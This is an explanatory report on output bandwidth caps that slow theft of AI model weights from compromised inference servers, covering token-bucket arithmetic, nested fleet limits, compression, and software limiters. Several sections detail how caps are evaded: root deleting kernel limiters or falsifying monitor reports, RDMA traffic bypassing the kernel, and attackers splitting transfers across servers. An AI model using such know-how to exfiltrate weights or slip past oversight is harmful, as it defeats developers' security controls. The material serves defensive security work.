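# Enforcing inference output caps outside a possibly compromised server

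## What an output cap is and why a compromised server matters

An output cap limits the rate or total number of bytes that may leave a server or group of servers. Companies that run large AI models are interested in these caps because they want to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that encode everything the model can do. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring or safeguards and without paying for the training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to secure weights, puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes.

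An inference server answers users' requests. To do so, it holds the model's weights, or a share of them, in the memory of its GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. It needs to send out only the generated text and some packaging around it. Models produce text in tokens, fragments of words that average four or five bytes in English, so a busy server generating roughly 5,000 tokens a second produces a little over 20 kilobytes of text each second. The fastest network cards now run at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, more than four million times that rate. A thief who compromised the server could use the spare capacity to copy out the weights.

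Model weights are so large that their size helps the defender, provided that something limits outgoing traffic (egress) to roughly what the generated text requires. Most secrets lack this advantage, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Emails and source code are small enough for an intruder to slip out among ordinary traffic. A cap does not stop an intruder from using the model inside a hacked data centre. Greenblatt lists such unmonitored use among the remaining problems, but judges it considerably less bad than losing the weights.

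### Theft time

The arithmetic behind a cap is one division:

theft time = weight size / permitted rate

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. An attacker could copy them out over an uncapped 800 Gb/s link in 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 10 seconds. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the copy would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. That cap still gives the busy server above about forty times the bandwidth its text takes up, which is enough for encryption, formatting and bursts of demand. A cap that exactly matched the text's bandwidth would lengthen the theft to about 17 months.

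The formula assumes one server, the full weights, and an attacker who can use the whole allowance. An attacker who controls many servers can combine their allowances, and one who compresses the weights first has less to send. The third assumption overestimates how much an attacker can send, because filling the whole allowance with weights would leave the server's real users without answers, and somebody will notice. Greenblatt expects that an attacker would have to hide the stolen data inside genuine responses, and could use only a small fraction of the bandwidth before the text became visibly odd.

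An output cap can give people time to intervene in a theft, but it doesn't stop the theft by itself. If sending the weights takes twelve days and nobody looks at the traffic in that time, the thief gets all of them. Thefts fall into three speeds. A fast theft finishes before any human could respond. An intermediate theft takes days, weeks or months, which is long enough for an alarm to go off and for an engineer to investigate and cut the link. A slow theft takes so long, say two years, that newer models have surpassed the stolen one by the time it finishes.

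| Permitted rate | Time to send 1 TB | Speed of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s (uncapped 800 Gb/s link) | 10 seconds | fast |
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | fast |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | intermediate |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | intermediate |
| 16 KB/s | about 2 years | slow |

The busy server needs more than 16 KB/s for its text alone, so on these figures a cap alone cannot make the theft slow. It can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, but without detection and response it only postpones the loss.

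### The attacker

Everything above assumes that the cap stays where its owner set it. Now suppose that an attacker has root on the GPU server, meaning full administrative control of the operating system on the host (the server itself, with its own processor and software). With root, the attacker can read the weights from memory, stop any program, and change any setting the operating system keeps. The attacker has no physical access to the server and, at first, controls no other device.

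This assumption is demanding but not far-fetched. RAND counts almost 30,000 publicly reported critical-severity software flaws over a decade, and it doubts that the popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other code. To defend against organised crime and insiders, RAND advises assuming that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities.

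An attacker with root on the host can edit a cap that the host's own software applies. The component that applies the cap, the enforcer, therefore has to be something that root on the host cannot reconfigure. Whether root can reconfigure a device does not depend on how far it is from the server. Root may be unable to reconfigure a card inside the server's case, but it can reconfigure a switch across the room if the switch's password is stored in a file on the host.

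Some attackers start with more:

- control of many inference servers at once;
- stolen administrator credentials for the cards, switches or gateways that apply the cap;
- an insider's legitimate right to change those devices;
- hardware that somebody tampered with before or after it reached the data centre.

Compromised hardware is a problem for any cap that relies on the server's network card because, according to RAND, network cards and GPUs are a particularly large gap in hardware auditing.

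### From the GPU to the customer

The data plane of a network device forwards, delays or drops traffic. Its management plane consists of the interfaces, accounts, networks and tools people use to configure and update it. A cap acts in the data plane, but people set its value through the management plane, so an attacker who cannot get extra data past a limiter may still be able to log in to it and raise the limit.

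The other pair is the two kinds of network card. A NIC, or network interface card, connects the host to the network by sending the operating system's packets over the cable. The host ordinarily configures it. A DPU, or data processing unit, does the same job but is also a small computer, with its own processor, memory and operating system. Its owner can configure it so that it looks like an ordinary card to the host, which cannot control the software running on it.

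Servers usually contain a separate small computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It works even when the host is switched off and lets administrators power, reset or reinstall the machine remotely, so controlling the BMC is close to controlling the host. The BMC also tends to have its own network port, and a cap on the main link doesn't limit bytes sent through that port.

A response takes the following route, with four places where a cap can sit.

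1. The GPUs compute the next token, and inference software on the host turns tokens into text and passes it to the operating system. Here the host's own software can apply a cap.
2. The NIC or DPU sends the packets out of the machine, and can limit the rate at which it does so.
3. The cable leads to the top-of-rack switch, to which all the servers of one rack connect. The switch can cap each server's port.
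4. The traffic crosses the data centre to a gateway, a separate machine through which inference traffic must pass on its way out, and from there goes over the internet to the customer. The gateway can apply a cap, and so can a link whose hardware is too slow to carry more.

Each step moves the enforcer further from an attacker who controls only the host, but also lets more traffic bypass it. Weights that one server copies to its neighbour in the same rack never reach the gateway, so a cap there does not apply to them until the neighbour tries to send them out.

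### Where the idea comes from

RAND published an interim report on protecting weights in 2023 and the full report in 2024, after interviewing some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker they should stop. Output limits first appear at SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and apply to researchers rather than customers. Production inference at SL3 is instead protected by an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens (or the scores the model assigns to them). Researchers who need to run arbitrary code next to the weights may do so on a server whose output channel carries at most 400 KB per hour. RAND gives this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second. The error makes little difference, because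 sending 1 TB at 400 KB per hour would take some 285 years.

SL4, which RAND designed against most operations by leading state-backed groups, extends the limit to every continuous output connection between the protected setup and the outside world. At this level RAND no longer trusts software to limit the rate and wants hardware to do it, such as cables with limited bandwidth. It suggests an annual total of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size, though it says the threshold needs more research.

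That figure is hard to square with a commercial service. For 1 TB of weights it comes to 1.6 KB per second, or roughly 350 tokens of plain text. RAND allows a protected setup to be anything from one device to a whole data centre, and 350 tokens a second is little for one busy server and absurd for a data centre. It is no surprise that the interviewees disagreed. Some held that rate limits are an incredibly useful tool that legitimate users would hardly feel, and others that they are ineffective and cannot be had without severe harm to legitimate use. (The SL5 Standard, named after RAND's top level, has since included a bandwidth control of its own.)

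In his post, Greenblatt largely examines whether a public service could operate under a limit on total uploads strict enough to prevent an attacker from stealing the weights, even after totally compromising the inference servers. Such a limit only makes sense if something other than those servers counts the bytes.

His first argument is economic. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling results, a developer that cares mostly about capability trains on about twenty tokens per parameter. If it expected customers to generate far more tokens than it trained on, it would do better to spend more on training. So the total number of tokens a company's best model ever generates should be within a few orders of magnitude of its parameter count, and perhaps about equal to it. He concedes that the argument is weaker for smaller, cheaper models, which have fewer bytes to steal and often handle much more traffic.

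His second step is to shrink the output. An inner data centre holds the valuable model, an outer one serves customers, and both hold a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The inner side uses the weaker model to predict each token of the answer and, using a standard technique called arithmetic coding, sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. The outer side runs the same weaker model and reconstructs the full text. Tokens that the weaker model predicts well take almost no data to send.

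Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on how many bits are needed to store each output token. OpenAI's chief executive had put the company's output at about 100 billion words a day, and Greenblatt supposes that a tenth came from GPT-4, which makes about 2 trillion tokens in six months. He takes GPT-4's weights to be about 1 TB when compressed. Those tokens would fill about 9 TB as plain text, nine times the size of the weights, but only 250 GB at one bit per token, a quarter of the size of the weights. His larger example, a future 100 TB model that writes a short book for every person on earth, depends on the same assumption. He gets 10 TB of output by assuming 0.1 bits per token. At one bit per token, the output would be 100 TB, the same size as the weights.

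There is little evidence for such compression. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger fine-tuned a larger and a smaller model from Pythia, a family of open research models, and trained the smaller one to imitate the larger one's answers. The outputs compressed to below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures. The models were weak and gave deterministic answers to simple instructions, so the result may not carry over to the more varied output of a frontier system.

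Greenblatt says he is not a security expert and that no expert reviewed the post. He guessed there was a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that serious effort on compression and limits would at least add a useful line of defence. The traffic figures date from 2024, and companies keep the current ones private.

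### What Anthropic has disclosed

In May 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under a stricter set of precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), it said it had put a cap into practice. The idea seems to have entered its public plans late. An October 2024 plan for ASL-3 security, on the page where Anthropic (2023) logs its Responsible Scaling Policy, has seventeen items, none of them an egress limit. Seven months later, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) puts "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" first in its list of new measures. The company describes most of the others as established good practice and this one as more experimental.

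The company gives three reasons for the limits. Setting a limit forced its engineers to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved detection straight away. Over time, it expects rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices. It also sees the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case those become necessary.

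In that report and the accompanying announcement, Anthropic doesn't name the device that applies the limit, give a rate, or say whether the limit covers a server, a cluster or a whole facility. The controls restrict data flowing "out of secure computing environments", which sounds like a boundary around a group of machines. Anthropic also wants them eventually to hold "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems", which no limit in the host's own software could do. But the preliminary version may have been built quite differently.

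The company's list of controls that third parties must match when they host its models does not mention egress limits either. The list opens with "including", so it may be incomplete, and it is unclear whether the cap extends to other companies' data centres.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted state attacks, but not targeted state operations or sophisticated insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A network engineer with rights over the switches but not the weights would seem to count as a basic insider, and so fall within scope, even though they might be able to lift the cap.

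Anthropic's documents from 2026 move towards isolation without settling the question. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap as of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February. The public text does not mention egress limits, and the company has redacted parts of it to avoid informing attackers. An earlier goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was to simulate isolated networks with "green lines" for a limited number of remote connections. In May the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, had put little work into the matching physical security, and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

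An isolated inference system that serves customers still has to send them answers, so planned isolation does not make the output cap redundant. If anything, it makes limiting the remaining connection more important. In the same October update, Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security, because it is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers. A company that owns its hardware has to decide who may reconfigure the network cards, switches and management controllers, which a company renting cloud machines usually leaves to the provider.

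## How a limiter counts and restrains outgoing bytes

A network link sends every packet at the same speed, whether or not a cap applies, and is idle between packets. A packet is a block of data, usually up to 1,500 bytes, with a header that gives the destination. An 800 Gb/s card sends a full one in 15 nanoseconds. A limiter therefore enforces a cap of 1 MB per second by limiting the total size of the packets sent over some period. To decide whether each packet may go, it usually follows a rule called the token bucket.

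### The token bucket

A token bucket is a counter of permissions to send. Each token permits one byte and is unrelated to the tokens a language model generates. The owner of the cap sets the refill rate R, in bytes per second, and the depth B, the most tokens the counter can hold. *Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002) gives the full procedure. It is an RFC, one of the numbered papers in which internet engineers publish their standards and design notes. With b as the current number of tokens, the procedure is as follows.

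1. The bucket starts full, so b = B.
2. When a packet of L bytes arrives, the limiter adds the tokens that have built up in the Δt seconds since it last looked, without going over the depth: b becomes min(B, b + R·Δt).
3. If b is at least L, the packet goes out and the limiter subtracts L from b.
4. If b is less than L, the packet does not go out, and b stays as it is.

If R = 1 MB/s and B = 100 KB, a server that has been quiet for a while has 100,000 tokens. It can send 66 full-size packets (99,000 bytes) at once, which leaves 1,000 tokens. The next packet needs 1,500, so it has to wait half a millisecond for the missing 500. From then on, the server can send a full packet every 1.5 milliseconds, which is 1 MB/s.

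The rule gives a guarantee that is easy to prove:

bytes sent in any window of length t ≤ B + R·t

At the start of a window of length t, the bucket holds at most B tokens, and it gains at most R·t more during the window. Each byte uses one token and the count never drops below zero, so the server can send at most B + R·t bytes. This holds whenever the window starts and however the sender times its packets. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) requires traffic that is to receive a guaranteed delay to stay within this bound over all time periods.

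Under this bound, sending out weights of size W takes at least (W − B)/R seconds. At 1 MB/s, stealing a 1 TB model takes 11.6 days, and a depth of 100 KB shortens that by only a tenth of a second. A depth of 100 GB would let a tenth of the model out immediately. The depth must still be at least the size of the largest packet, or that packet never gets through. Bernet also advises making B/R at least as long as the round trip between sender and receiver, because ordinary internet software sends in bursts and then waits for a reply. At 1 MB/s and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the minimum depth is the 100 KB used above.

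Some limiters follow a looser version of step 3. They let a packet through if any tokens are left, allow the count to go negative, and then block everything until it is positive again. A window can then exceed the bound by up to one packet, which is harmless here. The bucket starting full matters more, because the sender gets an extra B bytes each time somebody re-creates it. This is another reason to keep the depth small.

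### Dropping, delaying and marking

The bucket only determines which packets fit. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998) uses "policing" for discarding the excess packets and "shaping" for delaying them until they fit. A policer needs only the counter, while a shaper also needs memory for a queue and has to discard packets once the queue is full. The token bucket filter built into Linux is a shaper. According to LARTC's *tc tbf* manual page, it queues packets, up to a configured limit, until there are tokens for them.

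Shaping and policing let a thief take the same B + R·t bytes, but they affect ordinary users differently. Suppose a server sends a 1.5 MB image through the bucket above. A shaper with a long enough queue delivers it smoothly in about 1.4 seconds. A policer passes the first 100 KB and drops much of the rest, so the server has to resend the missing packets and slow down until its rate fits the limit. Policing does make it easy for the defender to count dropped packets. A server that normally sends 20 KB of text a second should rarely reach a limit of 1 MB/s, so a rising count of drops is worth investigating. A growing shaper queue is a similar warning sign, if somebody monitors its length.

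Many network devices can also mark excess packets and send them on, which can defeat a cap without any attack. *A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) defines a meter with two buckets that share one refill rate. It marks a packet green if the first bucket has enough tokens, yellow if only the second does, and red otherwise. Whoever configures the device decides what happens to each colour. In the paper's example, the network discards red packets and forwards yellow ones when it has room. The yellow packets then count towards what a thief can send, so the bound must include the depths of both buckets, as the documentation for *SingleRateThreeColorMeter* in the network simulator OMNeT++ explains.

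That lets through only a little extra burst, but the companion meter can let through much more. *A Two Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) gives the two buckets separate rates, a committed rate and a higher peak rate, and marks packets between the two yellow. If the committed rate is 1 MB/s, the peak rate is 10 MB/s, and the device forwards yellow packets, the effective cap is 10 MB/s. Shenker and colleagues recommend treating all excess packets as ordinary traffic, so that the network still delivers them if it has spare capacity. That is sensible for internet telephony, but on a nearly idle data-centre network it would amount to no cap. These schemes were designed to share capacity fairly among customers, not to contain a sender, so anyone who uses such a meter for an output cap has to configure it to drop excess packets.

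### Rates and budgets

A rate limit must be high enough for the busiest moments, so over a long period it allows far more data than the server needs to send. A 1 MB/s limit lets a server send 86.4 GB a day, or about 2.6 TB a month, which is enough for two and a half copies of a 1 TB model. The text it generates, at 20 KB/s or a little more, comes to less than 2 GB a day.

A budget limits the total instead. The enforcer keeps a running count of the bytes sent and cuts the traffic off, or raises an alarm, when the count reaches the allowance. With a budget of 20 GB a day, about ten times its daily text output, the server could still burst to 1 MB/s when demand required it, but stealing 1 TB would take 50 days, compared with 11.6 under the rate limit alone. A budget without a rate limit is much weaker, since an attacker could send the day's 20 GB in a fifth of a second on an 800 Gb/s link. If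 the count resets at midnight, an attacker can also send one day's allowance just before and another just after, so a 24-hour window can contain twice the daily budget.

Redwood Research considered a budget for the whole time a model is in service. If the total stays below the size of the weights after the thief has compressed them, the thief can't get a complete copy out through that link, however long they wait. RAND suggested a looser limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, under which a full copy would take 20 years. A popular model keeps producing text, so it eventually uses up a lifetime budget. Somebody must then have the right to raise it, and an attacker who acquires that right can get past the cap. A lifetime budget also requires the device to keep its count through a restart, which a token bucket hardly needs.

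### Which bytes count

A limit of "1 MB per second" allows different amounts of output depending on whether the limiter counts only the text, the whole packet, or everything sent on the wire. Heinanen and Guerin's meters count the packet, including its IP header, but not the header that each link adds. For full-size packets, this makes a difference of a few percent.

Whether the limiter counts whole packets or only their text matters a great deal for streamed text, because chat services prefer to send each token as soon as the model produces it. A packet's headers take at least 40 bytes, while the token itself takes four or five. A server that sends 5,000 tokens a second in 5,000 packets therefore sends more than 200 KB a second, around ten times the size of its text, before any encryption or formatting. Putting several tokens in each packet reduces this overhead and lets the owner set a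 tighter cap. Counting only the text would also lower the total, but an attacker with root on the host controls what goes into the headers too, so a cap against theft should count the whole packet. To handle tiny packets, Shenker and colleagues have the meter count every packet below a minimum size as if it were that size.

The cap needs to count only outgoing bytes, because weights arrive at an inference server from storage, and a 1 MB/s limit in both directions would make loading a 1 TB model take 11.6 days. An outbound limit slows loading much less, but it still has some effect because most of this traffic uses TCP, in which the receiver keeps confirming what has arrived. If the server sends one 40-byte confirmation for every two full-size packets, loading 1 TB produces nearly 14 GB of confirmations, which take almost four hours to send at 1 MB/s. Larger packets, and network cards that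 merge incoming packets before the server confirms them, shorten the wait considerably. Shortening it this way is better than lifting the cap during loading, which would leave the server uncapped for that time.

### How much traffic inference needs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic of inference servers in July 2026. They were studying verification, not theft, and wanted to know whether limiting traffic between servers could help an outside inspector confirm that a company was serving customers and not training a new model. Training on many servers requires them to exchange model updates continually, whereas servers that each answer their own users exchange little data.

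The test cluster had two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link between them. It ran text, image and video generation, then ordinary training, then DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and synchronise only every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Text generation | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation (one request every two seconds) | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
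| Ordinary training | about 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with nothing in between |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, which is well above the traffic from text generation and well below that from either kind of training. Generating one image every two seconds, a light load, already peaks at 70 percent of the limit, so a busy image service would need a higher cap or its own group of servers. Loading the model exceeded the limit, and they suggest allowing rare bursts or passing the weights through a trusted server first. An output cap avoids most of that problem because it doesn't count incoming bytes.

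They calculated a production system's traffic rather than measuring it. They took a unit of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and assumed up to 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU and two bytes per token, which gives 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes per second, or about 1.4 MB/s. They use the figure to show, correctly, that inference needs far less traffic than training, but it already exceeds their own limit of 1 MB/s. Two bytes per token is also a compact encoding, and plain text would need more than 3 MB/s before any headers. At 1.4 MB/s a thief could take 1 TB in a little over eight days, and at 3.2 MB/s in under four. A server generating 5,000 tokens per second would produce less than a hundredth of the unit's output, so a single cap for both would be far too loose for the server or far too tight for the unit.

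Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their experiment is small. They used models that fit on one or two GPUs, left out some production techniques for speeding up inference, and did not monitor management networks. Their monitor ran as ordinary software on the servers, so anyone in control of a server could have falsified its reports. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an alarm based on the rate could miss a burst between readings. They therefore added an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s. A token bucket checks every packet and so avoids this problem, but an hourly total is still useful alongside it because it can reveal a sender that stays just under the limit for a long time.

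### Many servers, one allowance

Suppose a company has 1,000 inference servers, each with a cap of 1 MB/s that works perfectly, and an attacker controls all of them. If each server sends a different thousandth of the weights, together they can send 1 TB in about 17 minutes without any server exceeding its limit.

An attacker who has broken into one machine in a fleet often has a good chance of breaking into the others, because they run the same software and usually accept the same administrators. The fleet therefore needs a cap on its combined output. Tightening the caps on individual servers isn't enough, because getting back to 11.6 days would limit each server to 1 KB/s, or a little over 200 tokens of plain text a second.

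Nested limits give each server a token bucket, each rack a bucket shared by its servers, and the facility one bucket for all traffic. A packet leaves only if the buckets at all three levels have enough tokens. The table assumes racks of 20 servers and caps of 1 MB/s per server, 5 MB/s per rack and 50 MB/s for the facility.

| Servers under the attacker's control | Time to send 1 TB with server caps only | Time with nested caps |
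|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 20 (one rack) | 14 hours | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 (the facility) | 17 minutes | 5.6 hours |

The fifty rack caps add up to 250 MB/s, five times the facility's cap of 50 MB/s. They are deliberately set this high because the racks are unlikely to all be at their busiest at once, and the slack lets one rack send a burst while others are quiet. The facility's cap can't go much lower than 50 MB/s, because 1,000 busy servers need over 20 MB/s for the text alone.

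Operators often spread one large model across several servers, which exchange data at very high speed for every token they generate. Capping all of one server's traffic at 1 MB/s would stop the model. So the lowest bucket has to sit around the whole group of servers running one copy of the model, or count only the packets that leave the group.

A facility-wide cap is simple to enforce when all traffic leaves through one device. If traffic leaves through ten, each device measures only its own traffic, and all ten have to share one budget. The simplest way to share a 50 MB/s budget is to limit each device to 5 MB/s. The total can then never exceed the cap, but a busy device has to reject traffic even when another is idle.

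A coordinator can avoid that waste by moving allowance to wherever the demand is. But if the enforcers send first and report afterwards, they can exceed the budget between reports. Ten enforcers that each apply the full 50 MB/s limit and report every ten seconds could together pass 5 GB in a period meant for 500 MB. A more careful coordinator subtracts tokens from the central count before handing them out in batches, and an enforcer may send only what it already holds. The total then stays within the budget even if the reports are late. The drawback is that some tokens lie unused with enforcers that don't need them, and an enforcer that loses contact with the coordinator soon runs out.

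Both schemes give more allowance to servers that generate more traffic, and a compromised server can generate any amount, which is a good reason to keep the server and rack caps underneath. The coordinator also becomes part of the enforcer, and anyone who can change its central count can raise the cap for the whole fleet.

### Compressing the weights and the text

Both sides can compress what they send. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed models much harder than companies do for everyday use, because a thief can repair the damage later with extra training. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained it on a billion tokens. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5 for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15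 is nearer 14, and the ratio is only about sevenfold for weights already stored at one byte per parameter. Sevenfold compression would shrink a trillion-parameter model from 1 TB to 144 GB and cut the time to steal it at 1 MB/s from 11.6 days to 40 hours. The larger Qwen2-7B, compressed to 2.26 bits, lost more accuracy, scoring 61.2 against 70.5 for the original, but it had only 50 million tokens of repair training. Their most alarming figure, 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, is based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and they did not test whether the model still worked.

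The defender can compress the text before it crosses the cap and restore it on the other side with a weaker model, as Greenblatt proposed. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their size with an open model, and to 0.09 with small add-ons trained on each topic. These ratios assume an original size of about two bytes per token, so the saving against plain text is larger. Asking the model to rewrite its answer briefly before compressing it reduced answers to competition maths problems to between 0.03 and 0.04 of their size, but the user then gets different wording. In their most extreme scheme, a small model drafts the answer and a large one replies to ten yes/no questions about it, which takes ten bits, or 0.0006 to 0.004 of a full response. With these replies, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent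 of the problems that only the large model had solved on easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. However, the large model was given the correct answer, and on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the scheme is a long way from a working service.

An accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, uses these ratios to estimate how long a theft would take. If a company sends 1 TB of text a day and caps output at just that amount, a thief needs one day to steal a 1 TB model. Lossless compression of the text extends this to five days, or ten with the topic add-ons. The post assumes the thief doesn't compress the weights. If the thief could compress a trillion parameters to 144 GB, the ten days would shrink to about a day and a half. It is unknown whether this is possible with a frontier model, and compressing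 that much data on the compromised servers would take computing power that the owner might notice.

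## Limits enforced by software on the server itself

The inference server is the cheapest place to put a cap. Linux already includes a token bucket rate limiter, so the owner needs no new hardware, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. Text passes through several layers of software between the GPUs and the network card, and the owner can set a limit in any of them.

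### The serving process and a local proxy

The serving process is the program that runs the model and turns its tokens into text. It handles each request separately, so it can limit each customer's output, or stop when it has sent far more bytes than its tokens would require. No other component has information this detailed about each request. But its limit covers only its own traffic, and any other program on the host can send data without going through it.

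An attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving process needs no further privilege to remove the limit, because the attacker now controls the memory that holds the limit's code and counter. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MTRDMA*, faced the same problem when they built a system to ration a network card's internal memory among customers who share a machine. Their check runs inside each customer's own program because it takes about 0.13 microseconds there, compared with 20 to 35 microseconds when a separate program does the check. They accept that a customer can skip or overwrite the check, and they don't claim it is a security boundary.

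A local proxy is a separate program on the same host that passes the model's answers to the network. It can count the bytes on each connection, and if it also does the encryption, it can check that the output looks like text. It runs under its own user account, so an attacker who has taken over only the serving process cannot edit its memory or settings. The proxy works only if a firewall rule blocks every other way out.

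The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* lists about forty privileges, called capabilities, into which Linux divides root's powers. An administrator can grant or withhold each one individually. Changing that firewall rule requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, and reading or altering another program's memory requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE. A serving process needs neither capability.

### Container rules

Many companies run their serving software in containers, groups of processes that have their own view of the file system and network but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many servers, manages them in units called pods. An administrator can attach a network policy to a pod, listing the addresses and ports the pod may communicate with.

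A Kubernetes network policy restricts which destinations a pod may contact but not how much it sends, so a pod that may contact the gateway may send it a terabyte. Reducing the number of destinations helps a cap, but the policy is easy to get wrong. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod with no policy may connect anywhere, and a policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports it. Most plugins ignore policies for pods that use the host's own network address. A pod can always exchange traffic with the host it runs on, and one that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may start unprotected. The policy system also cannot log the connections it blocks.

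Some plugins, including Cilium, add a limit on bytes. Cilium uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel after the kernel has checked them. An operator writes the limit into the pod's description. As Isovalent's *Addressing Bandwidth Exhaustion with Cilium Bandwidth Manager* explains, an agent on the host reads the limit and passes it to the eBPF program, which gives each packet an earliest departure time. The packet then waits at the host's network device until that time. In a test described in Cilium's *Bandwidth Manager* documentation, a limit of 10 megabits per second held a pod to 9.59, or about 1.2 MB per second, which is the scale an output cap needs.

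Cilium applies the limit to each pod, so ten copies of a pod get ten allowances. It also switches the limit off for any pod whose outgoing traffic is subject to a policy that inspects application data. A security team could therefore lose the byte cap by adding a stricter network policy. Anyone who can edit the pod's description or has root on the host can change the limit.

### The kernel's traffic control

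Below the containers, the kernel puts every outgoing packet into a queue for the right network device before passing it to the device's driver. The Linux manual's *tc(8)* describes how to attach a limiter to that queue. Its filters can sort packets by their headers, by control group (the kernel's label for a set of related processes), or with an eBPF program. A limit here covers every program that uses the kernel's network software, and it counts whole packets, headers included, as a cap against theft should. It usually cannot separate one customer's traffic from another's, because the serving process or proxy has already encrypted the text.

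Changing the limiter requires CAP_NET_ADMIN. A process with that privilege can delete the limiter with one command, and the kernel then goes back to a default queue with no rate limit.

| Where the limit sits | What it measures | Who can lift it, besides root |
|---|---|---|
| Serving process | Tokens and bytes per customer | Anyone who controls the process |
| Local proxy | Bytes on each connection through it | Anyone who controls the proxy or, by opening another way out, the firewall |
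| Network policy | Destinations, not volume | Anyone allowed to edit policies in the cluster |
| Cilium's limit | Bytes per pod | Anyone allowed to edit the pod's description |
| Kernel traffic control | Whole packets per group of processes | Any process with CAP_NET_ADMIN |

### Why root defeats them all

Root ordinarily holds every capability, so an attacker with root can delete a limit, load a kernel module that replaces the code applying it, or leave both in place and falsify the numbers that the monitoring software reports. The attacker does not need to find a flaw in the limiter, because it is designed to obey the administrator, and root access gives the attacker that role. As Wang and colleagues point out, a kernel or hypervisor can normally restrict programs because it runs at a higher privilege than they do. None of the host's own software has higher privilege than an attacker who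 controls the kernel.

The owner can divide root's powers into separate capabilities. A process that gives up a capability ordinarily cannot regain it, so the "root" user inside a well-configured container cannot control the host's limiter. This is worth doing, but it protects only against an attacker confined to the container. Some process on the host must keep the right to configure the network, and root as used here includes that right.

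### Traffic that never reaches the kernel's limiter

Even an intact limiter misses traffic sent by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network cards move data between the memories of two machines without involving their operating systems. Servers that share one large model often use RDMA. In *Harmonic* (2024), Lou, Kong and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70 percent of the traffic in Microsoft's Azure cloud is RDMA.

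According to *Userspace verbs access* in the Linux kernel documentation, a program first asks the kernel to set up a connection and register the memory it wants to use, and the kernel can refuse. After that, the program starts each transfer by writing directly to the card's registers, which the kernel has mapped into the program's memory. The card fetches and sends the data without involving the kernel, so the packets never enter the queue where the kernel's limiter sits. A limit of 1 MB per second could remain in force, with its counters near zero, while the same card sent data at full speed.

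Lou and colleagues, who wanted to stop cloud customers from slowing one another down, conclude that system software is "not a viable rate limit enforcement point" for RDMA. Standard packet-capture tools also miss RDMA traffic unless a special feature is turned on, which can slow the traffic down (NVIDIA, *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer*, 2024). Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test cluster used plain Ethernet with no direct RDMA between GPUs, so their results do not show how well a monitor on the host would handle RDMA traffic.

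RDMA also lets one machine read another's memory without involving the second machine's processor. If a server had opened the memory holding its weights to a compromised neighbour, the neighbour could copy them out, and a limiter that counts only what local programs send would not count the transfer.

An intruder doesn't necessarily need root to send data around the kernel's limiter. The kernel documentation describes the RDMA interface as safe for unprivileged programs and suggests opening it to them, so controlling a serving process that uses RDMA is enough.

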